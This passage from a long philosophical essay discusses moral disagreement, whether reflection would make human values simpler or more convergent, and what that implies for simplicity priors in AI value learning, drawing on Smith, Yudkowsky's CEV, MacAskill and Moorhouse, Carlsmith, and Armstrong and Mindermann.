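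In reply to Mackie's version, Enoch argues that moral disagreement has many other possible explanations. Moral questions can be complicated, people reason badly, and they find it hard to imagine being in someone else's position. Self-interest is especially important, and people can have much more to lose by accepting a moral claim than mathematicians usually have by accepting a theorem. For example, Peter Singer and Peter Unger argue that well-off people should give away almost everything they own to relieve famine. Even if they are right, it is unsurprising that most people disagree, since agreeing would mean giving up either their money or their good opinion of themselves.

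This is a better reply to Mackie than to Leiter, since philosophers seem to have little to gain from being Kantians instead of utilitarians.

Enoch also doubts that indeterminacy, meaning the lack of a correct answer, can explain much disagreement between people who believe in moral facts. If there is no fact about whether abortion is permissible, people who are sure that it is and people who are sure that it isn't are all mistaken, so we would have to explain two errors instead of one. If most moral disputes were like this, hardly any moral truths would be left.

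A different kind of reply applies the argument to itself. Philosophers disagree about whether there are moral facts as persistently as they disagree about which acts are right. Singh (2020), in *Moral Realism and Expert Disagreement*, argues that if expert disagreement shows that there is no fact of the matter, then there is no fact about whether moral facts exist. In that case, the denial of moral facts isn't true either.

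Sampson makes a similar charge against Leiter, whose argument seems to need a premise such as "if experts disagree about a subject for long enough, the best explanation is that there are no facts about it". This is a claim about knowledge or reality, and philosophers have disagreed about both for as long as they have disagreed about ethics. Leiter accepts that his reasoning may also count against much of the rest of philosophy. Sampson replies that if there are no facts in these areas, no fact makes the premise true. Leiter can say that the dispute about this premise is quite new, but then whether the premise holds up depends on whether future philosophers come to accept it.

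These replies work against the claim that disagreement always implies there are no facts, but they are less convincing against the claim that disagreement makes the absence of facts somewhat more probable. Astronomers once disagreed about whether black holes exist, and that may have been weak evidence against there being a settled answer, but better evidence outweighed it.

Singh also argues that disagreement has no evidential value, because other philosophers have used agreement to argue against moral facts. Finding the truth about an objective subject is usually hard, so widespread agreement might suggest that there is nothing to find. But disagreement could still support one conclusion even though people draw opposite conclusions from it, because one of them may have estimated the probabilities better.

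The debate about moral facts has the same form as the debate about complexity. In both, one side proposes what it considers the best explanation for philosophers' failure to agree, and critics offer others, such as bias or the difficulty of the subject. But the argument for complexity is less likely to undermine itself. Endless disagreement about whether values are complex might suggest that the question has a complicated answer, but the argument could still be sound.

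Lasting disagreement also supports both conclusions, so they share the increase in probability it provides. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives a 40% probability to a simple moral truth, 40% to a complex one and 20% to none. Lasting disagreement has a probability of 55% if the truth is simple, as in the earlier model with q at 0.5, and 98% in the other two cases. Given lasting disagreement, the probabilities become 27% for a simple truth, 49% for a complex one and 24% for none. If the third possibility were excluded and the other two began at even odds, the probability of a complex truth would be 64%.

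If there is no moral truth, we can't measure its complexity, but we can still ask whether human values are complex, because people would still have desires and make judgments. Leiter's own explanation assumes that people have psychological needs, which might be simple or complex. The question may have many answers, though, since different people have different needs.

Some questions could also lack answers even if others have them. Parfit (2017), in *Response to Simon Kirchin*, says that some normative questions are indeterminate. Suppose a person's values rule out critical levels below 5 and above 15 but favour nothing in between. Each exact level would give a different complete ranking of worlds, and most of these rankings would need a very long description because the level has so many decimal places. But "anything from 5 to 15" is a short description. If we insist on a single complete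 ranking, we may be measuring the complexity of details that the person never cared about.

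## Whether reflection would make values simpler or more alike

Someone who has never thought about critical levels might settle on one after thinking for long enough. They might also give up something they want now, such as revenge. Philosophers' present disagreements are therefore evidence about the values people would have after reflection only if we know what reflection does. It could make a person's values shorter or longer to describe, and it could make different people's values more or less alike.

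### Adjusting judgments and principles

Most moral philosophers use a method of reflection that John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. A person starts with considered judgments, the ones they make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. They look for principles that account for these judgments. When a principle and a judgment conflict, they revise one of them, and they continue until everything fits. In the narrow version, they only tidy up their original judgments. In the wide version, they also consider rival principles, arguments and relevant science, and may end up with very different views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the pure wide version as impossibly demanding, because there are always more principles and arguments to consider.

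Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives a small example. Someone believes that:

- a judge must not frame an innocent person to stop rioters from killing five hostages
- a bystander may divert the trolley from five people to one
- a bystander must not push a man off the footbridge to save the five.

They then consider the principle that nobody may kill one person to save five. It fits the judgments about the judge and the footbridge, but it forbids diverting the trolley. They can keep the principle short by dropping the judgment about diverting, as Judith Jarvis Thomson did in 2008 after defending it for years. Or they can keep all three judgments and make the principle longer, perhaps by distinguishing killing as a means from killing as a side effect.

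The choice depends partly on what they want from a theory. Freivogel uses a computer model that scores each combination of judgments and theory:

score = 0.55 × fit + 0.35 × system + 0.10 × faithfulness

"Fit" measures how well the judgments match what follows from the theory. "System" is higher for theories with few principles and many implications, and "faithfulness" is higher when the judgments stay close to the original ones. With these weights, the program drops the judgment about diverting the trolley. But the trolley case doesn't determine what the weights should be, so someone who cared more about faithfulness could reasonably keep the judgment and look for a more complicated principle.

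### From present values to values on reflection

Let p be the probability that people's present values are complex, k the chance that complex values stay complex after reflection, and n the chance that simple values become complex. Then:

P(complex on reflection) = k × p + n × (1 − p)

Suppose, for illustration, that k is 0.5 and n is 0.1. If the history of ethics raises p from 80% to 90%, the probability that values are complex on reflection rises only from 42% to 46%, because the formula multiplies any change in p by k − n, which here is 0.4. If k and n were equal, even certainty about people's present values would not change the probability that their values on reflection are complex.

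### What would survive

Wei Dai doubts that we have good reason to think k is high. He accepts that people's apparent values are complex, but suspects that much of this complexity comes from behaviour that few people would endorse as part of their values, such as the involuntary cursing of some people with Tourette's syndrome.

One reply is that people would keep some of their complicated values on reflection. Without boredom, a person might be content to repeat a single perfect experience forever, and most people find this awful. Few would agree to lose their sympathy for others either. Dai answers that he sometimes wishes he were less easily bored. When he asked himself why a future without boredom seemed bad, he found that he disliked things being too easy, and he suspected this came from wanting to look like someone who enjoys a challenge. He didn't want to base his values on that. The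 longer he thought about sympathy, the less clear it became why he should keep it either.

This is only one person's introspection, and people are often wrong about their own reasons, like the men who explained why they preferred a photograph they had rejected. But it shows that a thoughtful person can doubt values that others consider obviously permanent.

Dai also questions where the burden of proof lies. He thinks people need a reason to turn an inclination into a value, whereas his critics assume people need a reason to discard one. Suppose someone has 100 inclinations and, after much thought, finds reasons to reject 20, reasons to endorse 10, and no reason either way for the other 70. They end up with 80 values if they keep whatever they have no reason to reject, but only 10 if they adopt just what they have a reason to endorse.

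Some values also give people reasons to keep them. A mother who considers giving up her love for her daughter will notice that her daughter would be worse off, and because she loves her daughter, this is a reason not to do it. A desire for varied experiences may sustain itself in the same way. A person's values on reflection are simply the ones that survive it, so the mother's love can be one of them without her having to justify it to a stranger. False beliefs can also sustain themselves, as when a conspiracy theorist treats every denial as further proof, but this is no reason to keep them, because a belief can be false however firmly someone holds it.

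Another critic argues that simple values would be an extraordinary coincidence. Brains contain a huge amount of accidental detail, and expecting it all to fit a short summary would be like expecting the air in a room to gather in one corner. Dai replies that many things are simple, including much of mathematics, so the critic has to show that values are not among them. The comparison with air also does less damage to Dai's position than it seems to, because two numbers, temperature and pressure, describe the air well enough for many purposes, even though nobody can briefly describe the position of every molecule. Whether a short description of a person would be enough depends on which details matter to that person.

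The result may also depend on how much people already like simplicity. Someone who dreads losing their more complicated values will reflect cautiously and protect them, while someone who thinks values ought to be simple will quickly dismiss the exceptions. Both could be satisfied with the result. Critics say the second person might lose this preference if they understood psychology better, since complicated things such as happiness can feel simple from the inside. They add that Occam's razor is a reason to prefer simple hypotheses about facts, not a reason to want fewer things. The point about Occam's razor is a good objection to anyone who likes simple values because scientists prefer simple theories, but it does not refute someone who just likes simple values. So k may be high for some people and low for others.

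### Whether fully rational people would agree

In his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, Michael Smith argued that fully rational people would come to want the same things. By "fully rational" he meant someone who has no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, deliberates correctly, is not depressed or apathetic, and tries to make their desires coherent. His main evidence was that moral argument tends to produce agreement. People have resolved moral disputes that once seemed hopeless, and he thought the best explanation was that they were discovering moral truths that are far from obvious.

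Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, objects that much of this agreement had other causes, such as a shared religion or moral vocabulary, a speaker who was persuasive for reasons unrelated to the argument, or dissenters who were in no position to object. To support his claim, Smith would need a series of cases in which people from radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and logic. The agreement about slavery is perhaps the most promising candidate, but abolitionists also appealed to religion and governments used force.

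Nobody expects reason to make everyone prefer chocolate ice cream, so differences in taste seem to be an easy counterexample. Smith replied that tastes are part of a person's circumstances. He preferred beer, but could agree with a wine drinker that anyone who prefers wine has a reason to go to a good wine bar. In the earlier notation, this moves tastes from V, a person's basic values, to F, the facts. People can then agree more easily, and the rule they share is much shorter, though the list of tastes is as long as before.

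Sobel points out that this does not work for what Allan Gibbard calls ideals. Someone who dislikes spinach is happy to eat it in an imagined situation where they like it, but someone who opposes cruelty does not want to be cruel even if they would enjoy it. Some people treat dressing well as an ideal, and others as a matter of taste. Fully rational people would therefore have to agree about which preferences are tastes and about all their ideals, including personal ones that have little to do with morality.

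Michael Smith now accepts that his argument failed. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Each considers the other's premises carefully, finds satisfactory grounds for rejecting them, and reaches a reflective equilibrium, but Shinger's theory is utilitarian and Shcanlon's is based on principles that people could justify to one another. To say that one of them reasoned badly, we would have to know which premises deserved to be believed. We can't choose the premises by asking which lead to the moral truth, because the agreement of ideal reasoners was supposed to show that such a truth exists.

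Smith has since tried to derive moral obligations from what it is to be an agent, meaning a being that forms beliefs about the world and acts to satisfy its desires. He argues that a proper account of the agent that does this best would reveal obligations that apply to every agent able to reflect. If he is right, at least part of moral truth follows from a fairly short starting point. This would be good evidence that moral truth is simple, but weaker evidence about what people would value after reflection, since Shinger and Shcanlon might reject this argument too.

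### Acting only on what people agree about

A well-known proposal for using values on reflection, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), depends less on complete agreement. It suggests that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were. In its simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B.

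Other cases require more guesswork. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others, when in fact Fred hates him. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of what Fred really wants, because a less hateful Fred would be horrified by it. He also describes three things that make predictions of what a person would want less reliable. "Spread" is how unpredictable the person's future wishes are, "muddle" is how far those wishes contradict each other, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain them to the person today.

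The word "coherent" means that the AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so this is not a majority vote. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. In an example from Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, nearly everyone might want an AI not to turn them into paperclips, but people might never agree about pizza toppings. The AI should protect everyone from being turned into paperclips and let them choose their own toppings. Yudkowsky writes there that he doubts that all humans are implicitly asking the same moral questions.

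The values people agreed on might be much simpler than the values of any one of them. If two people each care about 100 things but share only five, the shared list is short because they differ. A short list of things everybody wants on reflection would therefore be poor evidence that anyone's values are simple.

### Why small differences might grow

In a summary of Forethought's essay on convergence from August 2025, the philosopher Will MacAskill says he has been surprised by how many people, including some who do not believe in objective moral truth, expect nearly everyone to converge on the best understanding of ethics. He and his co-author, Fin Moorhouse, think such widespread convergence is unlikely.

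People today agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but we can infer little from this about what they ultimately value, because these things are useful for almost any purpose. A hedonist wants people to be healthy because illness is unpleasant, and someone who thinks that satisfied preferences are what matter wants the same because most people prefer to be healthy. With much better technology, the hedonist might aim for a state of undifferentiated bliss in which people have hardly any preferences left, which the other person would consider a disaster.

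Some present agreement may also come from pressure to conform. In 1890, after heavy pressure from the American government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a divine revelation, and the church gave up polygamy. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, and their disapproval seems sincere even though it began as outward compliance.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who leave the same spot and walk ten metres must still be close together, but after 100 miles they may be far apart. If their directions differ by five degrees, they will be about 0.9 metres apart after ten metres and almost nine miles apart after 100 miles. If each instead changes direction at random with every step, the typical distance between them grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so walking 100 times as far puts them about ten times as far apart.

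The comparison assumes that the walkers have no common destination, but people who start in different valleys and always walk uphill may meet at the same summit. Convergence therefore depends on whether something draws people towards the same moral views. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this question separately under moral realism and antirealism.

If moral realism is true, some moral facts do not depend on what anyone thinks, and good reasoning might lead people to them. But these facts could seem bizarre or require people to do things they do not want to do. According to internalism, believing that an act is wrong necessarily gives a person some motivation to avoid it. If internalism is right, people might avoid learning moral facts that would motivate them to act against their own interests. According to externalism, the opposing view, people could learn the facts and remain unmoved,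 like someone who believes they should give more to charity but doesn't.

If antirealism is true, there are no objective moral facts for people to converge on. An antirealist might still define what is good as whatever a person would want after ideal reflection. But MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that someone who doubts that there are objective moral facts has little reason to believe in one objectively correct way to reflect. If people choose their own ways of reflecting, they will probably reach different conclusions.

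They support this by pointing to "free parameters", the details that a general theory leaves open. Two people who both become classical utilitarians still have to decide what counts as pleasure, which kinds of brain or machine produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best. People who adopt other views must also decide whether anything besides well-being matters and how to weigh one good against another. The method of reflection has free parameters too, such as how much weight to give simplicity and how far a person is willing to move from their original views.

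A few free parameters can make people disagree without making their values complex. Suppose two utilitarians face 30 yes-or-no questions and answer each independently, with even odds. The chance that they agree on all 30 is one in 2^30, or about one in a billion. Yet specifying one person's answers adds only 30 bits to the description of their values.

Forethought's standard for agreement is also very demanding. The essay assumes that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so two people whose values differ slightly may each think the other's ideal future wastes nearly all of it. People could fail to converge by this standard and still agree about almost every choice they face today.

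### Whether fragile values divide people

Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, raises a related problem in his 2024 essay *An even deeper atheism*. If value is as fragile as Yudkowsky argues, a powerful AI whose goals differed slightly from ours might create a future worth almost nothing. But people's goals also differ, so someone else's ideal future might be nearly worthless to us too.

Similar goals can lead to very different outcomes when someone pursues them to the limit. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. In ordinary life they support many of the same charities. With unlimited power, the first group would fill the universe with bliss, and the second might be content to leave it empty. Carlsmith has friends who would accept a future of endlessly repeated perfect experiences,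 or of life in experience machines. Yudkowsky has used both as examples of futures that have lost nearly everything of value.

Defenders of fragility can reply that people's values would become similar enough on reflection, since humans have similar brains, bodies and upbringings, which an AI might not share. Carlsmith calls this expectation of convergence a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis", because nobody has shown that these similarities are great enough to make values converge. He still thinks that a great many humans would create a far better future than a machine that wanted only paperclips, and that the assumptions behind extreme fragility are questionable.

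The claim that human values are complex and fragile is in tension with the claim that all humans share them. The more details a description of values must get exactly right, the more ways two people can differ in one that matters. A common human nature could keep those details the same, but that needs separate support.

### What simulations and experiments have found

Computer simulations can test whether reflective equilibrium makes people more alike under stated assumptions. Freivogel generated random sets of arguments about seven sentences and gave simulated people random starting judgments. Among the 2,444 pairs in which each person reached exactly one full equilibrium, 648 (27%) reached the same one. In a wider comparison that included people who could reach several equilibria, the share of pairs whose judgments were logically compatible rose from 7% to 31%.

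In another test he tried every possible starting point for 30 sets of arguments. In a typical set, about 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, but there were only 22 different equilibria among the results. Specifying one of 870 starting points takes nearly ten bits and specifying one of 22 results takes about 4.5, so reflection removed more than half of the variety, measured in bits. But it did not produce a consensus, because in all 30 sets every sentence was part of some equilibrium and so was its negation.

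Freivogel thinks the preference for simple, wide-ranging theories explains much of the increase in agreement. When he gave it more weight, more of the results were compatible. But all his simulated people gave simplicity the same weight and knew the same arguments. Real people differ in both respects, and how much they value simplicity may be one reason they still disagree.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, reach a less hopeful result by simulating people who consider one case at a time. In their example, someone who wants to maximise average well-being hears an argument that eugenics would do this. If the conclusion seems wrong, the person can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the principle or become more tolerant of cases that don't quite fit it. The simulated people tended to diverge, and could do so even when they shared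 intuitions, began with the same principle and handled conflicts in similar ways. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that real communities reach agreement partly because people talk to each other.

Experiments show that argument can change moral opinions without making them more alike. In 2020 Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer published a study of 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes. Some read an article in favour of vegetarianism and discussed it for 50 minutes, while the others did the same with an article about charity. Afterwards, 43% of the first group agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29% of the second. The discussion also seems to have affected what students ate, since the share of their larger campus food purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% in the first group and did not change in the second.

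The students who had discussed meat were more divided than the others. The chance that one of two randomly chosen students agrees with the statement and the other doesn't is 49% in the first group and 41% in the second. But if argument kept persuading more students, disagreement would peak when half of them agreed and then decline. A short-term increase in disagreement can be a stage on the way to consensus, as it presumably was with slavery. The students also read an argument for only one side, so the experiment tested persuasion more than balanced reflection.

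Discussion can bring people closer when that is its purpose. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues reported in *Science* on an AI system that wrote statements of common ground for small groups discussing British social and political issues. The research involved 5,734 participants, and group members often moved towards a shared position. But a shared statement may be a compromise between people whose ultimate values still differ.

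Language models have absorbed a vast range of moral arguments, but their judgments are weak evidence about whether reflection would make people's values more alike. In 2025 Pratik Sachdeva and Tom van Nuenen asked seven models who was to blame in more than 10,000 everyday conflicts described on Reddit. Each model was fairly consistent in its own answers, but the models agreed little with each other. Agreement would have been weak evidence of convergence, because developers train their models on much of the same text. The disagreement is not strong evidence against convergence either, because developers also train their models to respond in particular ways, and answering a question about blame is very different from years of reflection.

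### Shorter values and greater disagreement

Reflection could change how complex people's values are without making people more alike, or the reverse:

| | People become more alike | People become less alike |
|---|---|---|
| Values become shorter | Everyone becomes a classical utilitarian | Some want the most happiness, others only the least suffering |
| Values become longer | Everyone adopts the same detailed list of goods and exceptions | Each person develops a different list |

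Moral philosophers have probably reflected on their values more than most people, and some seem to have ended up with simpler values that differ more from one another. A future utilitarian and a future Kantian may have started with much the same inconsistent opinions and then given up different ones. If reflection usually works like this, that is a reason to raise q, the chance of some other obstacle to agreement, when we ask about the values people would hold after reflection.

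But many philosophers have not simplified their values, including particularists and those who think several different things make a life go well. People who already like simple theories may also be more likely to become utilitarians, in which case their preference for simplicity did not come from reflection.

Researchers could test this more directly by repeating the kidney experiments with the same people before and after several weeks of reading and discussion. If a short rule predicted more of each person's choices afterwards, but these rules differed more from person to person, reflection would have made their values simpler but less alike.

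## What disagreement implies for simplicity priors in value learning

Anyone who repeated the kidney experiments would have to decide how long a rule to fit to each person's choices. A longer rule can always match more choices, so researchers need a reason to stop adding to it. A simplicity prior provides one by halving a hypothesis's starting weight for every extra bit of description. If the history of ethics shows that human values are complex, perhaps designers of value-learning systems should weaken or drop this preference for short rules.

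### Why short rules get extra weight

The usual argument for short rules is that they prevent overfitting, in which a learner matches accidents in its data and then predicts new cases badly. Suppose someone answers 100 yes-or-no moral questions, and ten of the answers are slips they would take back. A rule with 100 adjustable bits can reproduce every answer, including the slips, by listing them, but the list doesn't help predict the answer to question 101. A 20-bit rule is too short to list the answers, so if it fits most of them, it has probably captured a real pattern in the person's judgments.

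Learning theory makes this more exact. Suppose a learner considers N rules and picks one that fits every judgment so far. To be 1 − δ confident that the chosen rule is wrong about at most a fraction ε of new cases, it is enough to have:

judgments ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

There are about 2^50 rules of 50 bits. To be 95% confident that the rule it picks is wrong in at most 10% of cases, a learner needs 377 judgments. If the rules are 400 bits long, it needs about 2,800.

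The formula depends on how many rules the learner considers, so someone who chose 2^50 very long rules in advance would get the same guarantee. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann has used learning theory to argue that such results don't justify preferring simple hypotheses, since equally efficient methods could favour the most complex ones. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that he omits parts of the methods that prevent them from favouring complexity. But they defend the methods as a practical basis for algorithms, not as proof that the truth tends to be simple. A person can therefore use short rules to avoid overfitting without believing that human values are simple.

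People also favour simple hypotheses because simple laws have worked well in physics, but this is a weaker reason when the subject is a brain full of accidental detail. One of Wei Dai's critics thinks the hypothesis that values are simple deserves no more initial attention than the hypothesis that the future should contain an exact copy of the critic as of 1995. That seems too strong, since simple rules predict a good deal of what people choose.

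A learner also has to favour some patterns of answers over others to learn anything about answers it hasn't seen. Suppose it treats all 2^1,000 possible ways of answering 1,000 yes-or-no questions as equally likely. After it has seen 999 answers, it still gives a yes to the last question a probability of 50%, because two patterns remain and only one of them ends in yes. The learner could favour patterns that resemble other people's answers instead of those with the shortest descriptions.

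Someone who is sure that values are complex still doesn't know which complex theory is right. In an online debate, one participant compares ethics to weather forecasting. Storms are complicated, but forecasters still begin with simple models and add detail where the predictions fail, because detail added only to make a model look realistic will probably be wrong. Another participant answers that if values are certainly complex, a simple theory is certainly wrong and a complicated one only probably wrong. The first argument holds for a model that its users expect to correct, and the second holds for a theory offered as finished, such as the one the Golem Genie would enforce forever.

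### The history of ethics in bits

In the earlier model, lasting disagreement favoured complexity by a likelihood ratio of 9.8 if nothing else would have kept philosophers from agreeing. Since log2(9.8) is about 3.3, this evidence offsets 3.3 bits of extra description length. If q, the chance of some other obstacle, is 0.5, the ratio is 1.8 and the evidence offsets only 0.8 bits.

Theories of value can easily differ in length by hundreds of bits. A simplicity prior gives a 50-bit rule a lead of 350 bits over a 400-bit rival, and the whole history of ethics reduces that lead by about 3 bits. Four answers from one person could reduce it by 4 bits, if the longer rule predicts each answer with certainty and the shorter one gives each answer even odds.

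The calculation is different for whole classes of theories. If someone gives the class of 50-bit rules and the class of 400-bit rules even odds, a likelihood ratio of 9.8 raises the probability of the longer rules to 91%, as before. But that 91% is spread over about 2^400 rules, and disagreement among philosophers doesn't help anyone choose among them.

Most people refuse the experience machine, which counts against every rule that would have them enter it, whatever the rule's length. A value learner could therefore learn more from philosophers' counterexamples and people's reactions to them than from the fact that no theory has won. The class probability is still useful for deciding how far to trust a short rule that has worked so far.

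### When a longer rule is worth its length

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 yes-or-no judgments and wants the shortest complete record of them. Without a rule, the record takes 1,000 bits. With one, the researcher writes down the rule and then the exceptions. If a fraction e of the rule's predictions are wrong, recording where the errors fall takes about H(e) bits per judgment:

H(e) = −e × log2(e) − (1 − e) × log2(1 − e)

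A 50-bit rule with 10% errors needs 50 + 469 = 519 bits. A 400-bit rule with 3% errors needs 400 + 194 = 594, so the shorter rule wins even though it makes more than three times as many mistakes. With more judgments the result changes:

| Judgments | 50-bit rule, 10% errors | 400-bit rule, 3% errors | No rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97 bits | 419 bits | 100 bits |
| 1,000 | 519 bits | 594 bits | 1,000 bits |
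| 1,275 | 648 bits | 648 bits | 1,275 bits |
| 10,000 | 4,740 bits | 2,344 bits | 10,000 bits |

The longer rule overtakes the shorter one after about 1,275 judgments. If the researcher gives it a 3.3-bit advantage because philosophers disagree, it does so after about 1,263. A simplicity prior therefore delays the discovery of complex values without preventing it, and allowing for philosophers' disagreement shortens the delay by only about twelve judgments.

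The Moral Machine data show the same trade-off on a larger scale. The final rule of Agrawal and colleagues has up to 126 more independent numbers than their hybrid rule, or about 1,400 bits at 11 bits each, and raises accuracy from 75.6% to 76.8%. By the formula above, this saves about 0.02 bits per decision, which makes up for the rule's extra length after roughly 70,000 decisions. They had 15 million decisions, but a researcher with only a few thousand would have had good reason to stop at the hybrid rule.

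But the calculation counts every error equally, and following the hybrid rule sometimes means killing a person to spare an animal. Someone who plans to act on a rule should therefore check separately for its worst errors.

### Two short rules for two groups

Errors can also come from fitting one rule to people who follow different rules. Suppose 100 people give ten judgments each. Half follow one 50-bit rule, half follow another, and the two rules differ on 30% of cases. A researcher who applies the first rule to everyone will get 30% of the second group's judgments wrong, or 15% of all judgments. Recording the judgments this way takes 660 bits, 50 for the rule and 610 to correct the errors. Using both rules takes only 200 bits, 100 for the rules and 100 for a one-bit label showing which rule each person follows.

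People split evenly on the disputed cases, so any single rule for everyone gets half of those judgments wrong, however complex it is. Disagreement of this kind calls for two simple models, one for each side. A researcher who takes it as a sign of complexity and lengthens the rule will be fitting noise.

The researcher needs enough judgments from each person, though. With one or two each, a single rule gives a shorter record than two rules (111 bits against 200 for one judgment each). With three or more, two rules give the shorter record. Many people who rate answers for AI companies may differ in ways that too few ratings per person would hide.

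Pooling such ratings can also produce a ranking that hardly anyone intended. In 2023 Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved that the standard way of training on pooled preferences in effect ranks answers by Borda count, a voting method that scores each option by the number of options ranked below it on each ballot. If 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, then B gets the highest score even though most raters rank A first.

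Some newer methods preserve the differences between raters. In *Jury Learning* (2022), Mitchell Gordon and colleagues predict how each rater would respond and let the system's designers choose whose judgments count. Decomposed Reward Models, which *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* cites, use principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the main directions along which data vary. Each direction becomes a scale of preference, and the system adapts to a new user by combining these scales differently, without further training. Among the first 100 of 2,048 directions, most of those that predicted preferences well were in the first 40. This suggests that people's preferences between chatbot answers differ in a manageable number of ways, though it doesn't settle whose preferences should take priority when they conflict.

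### Telling values from mistakes

The calculations so far treat judgments as a fair guide to values. But people make mistakes, and a value learner has to work out which parts of someone's behaviour are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a set of values, which gives every action a score, and a "planner", which turns those values into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. An observer sees only the behaviour that the values and planner produce together.

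Take the smoker who buys cigarettes every evening while trying to quit. At least three odd accounts fit everything this person does:

- They are perfectly rational and value doing exactly what they do. Each action they take scores 1 and every alternative scores 0.
- They are perfectly anti-rational. Each action they take scores −1, every alternative scores 0, and they always pick the worst.
- They have no values. The planner produces the same behaviour whatever the values are.

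All three are nearly as short as any account can be. Suppose someone has found the shortest combination of values and planner that reproduces the behaviour. Running it gives the behaviour, and a few more lines of code turn that into any of the three, provided that the programming language can express these steps briefly. One of them, for example, is "score 1 for whatever this program does, and choose the highest score".

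A fourth, more worrying account is the correct description of the smoker with every value reversed and a planner that seeks the lowest score. It describes a smoker who wants to be healthy as wanting to be ill. If the reversal adds three bits, a simplicity prior gives this account an eighth of the weight of the correct one. More observation can't change that ratio, because both accounts predict the same actions and the likelihood ratio is always 1.

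A machine that acted on the wrong account could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result that whatever such a machine does, it can't rule out values by which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss. David Hume raised the underlying problem when he argued that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be without some further assumption.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the correct account is longer than the odd ones. A correct account must include how biased people are in each situation. In one experiment, for example, the digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The three odd accounts leave out this kind of detail because they treat all behaviour as flawless, perverse or aimless.

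Armstrong and Mindermann's last reason is that people have tried for thousands of years to find a simple theory of human rationality and have failed. They call this "indicative – though not a proof". The argument has the same weakness as the one from failed moral theories, because its strength depends on what else could have made the search fail.

Critics reply that the argument would also imply that physicists cannot find the laws of nature. Physicists also explain events with a pair, initial conditions and laws. They could instead assume an empty initial state and a single law that lists everything that ever happens, but nobody thinks this makes Occam's razor useless in physics. The critics also point out that the correct account of a person may be very long and still be the shortest one that fits their behaviour, since real wants and habits of thought presumably produced it.

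This is a good reply to the claim that the correct account is longer than the odd ones, but it does not rule out the reversed account. If two physical theories differ only by a pair of minus signs that cancel out, a physicist can use either to predict an eclipse, but a machine that tries to give people what they want must get the sign right. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* makes a similar distinction between describing people to predict them and describing them to satisfy their preferences.

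Value learners therefore need what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which say what counts as a value or as reasonable behaviour. For example, a learner might assume that people usually pursue their values at least moderately well, or that a sincere "I wish I could quit" is better evidence than a purchase. People often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so they must share some assumptions like these. A bit or two of extra information might rule out the three odd accounts, but slightly more elaborate ones could take their place.

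### Assumptions that narrow the possibilities

Researchers have since tried several assumptions about how people make mistakes. The simplest is that the mistakes are random. According to the survey *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023), models that assume this do significantly worse than models that include systematic biases.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests assuming that people are "resource rational", meaning that they make good use of limited time and brainpower. A habit may look irrational in one case but save a lot of planning overall. Unlike a simplicity prior, this assumption might distinguish the smoker's values from their reverse, since limited time and brainpower wouldn't lead someone to fail at everything they value. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered related ideas, which they thought extremely difficult to apply in practice. They also objected that redefining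 biases as good solutions in ancestral environments treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

Another common bias concerns time. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward t days away counts for:

value = reward / (1 + c × t)

With c = 1, someone prefers $100 today (worth 100) to $110 tomorrow (worth 55). But they prefer $110 in 31 days (3.44) to $100 in 30 days (3.23), so they will change their mind as the date approaches. A smoker who always plans to quit next month may discount this way. A learner that assumes steady discounting would have to conclude that the smoker's values keep changing. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) works out exactly how ambiguous a person's rewards remain under models of this kind, and finds that the ambiguity depends on which model the observer assumes.

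People may also still be learning how to get what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone learn, as when a film service watches a new user try every genre before settling on thrillers. The paper compares two kinds of learner.

The first kind of learner makes fewer and fewer serious mistakes, so the average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. The observer can do well by guessing that the learner's most recent choice is the best one. The observer's total loss is then at most one unit more than the learner's. But no method is guaranteed to find out how much the learner values the other options. Someone who always ends up watching thrillers might find comedies nearly as good, or might hate them.

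The second kind of person never stops making mistakes, but makes serious ones less often. If their estimates of the options become accurate, the observer can recover the strength of their preferences too. For example, if they choose between a thriller and a comedy by the formula that predicted Moral Machine decisions, and pick the thriller 73% of the time, the thriller is worth about one unit more to them. The observer can learn this from the person's mistakes only because the observer knows how randomly the person chooses.

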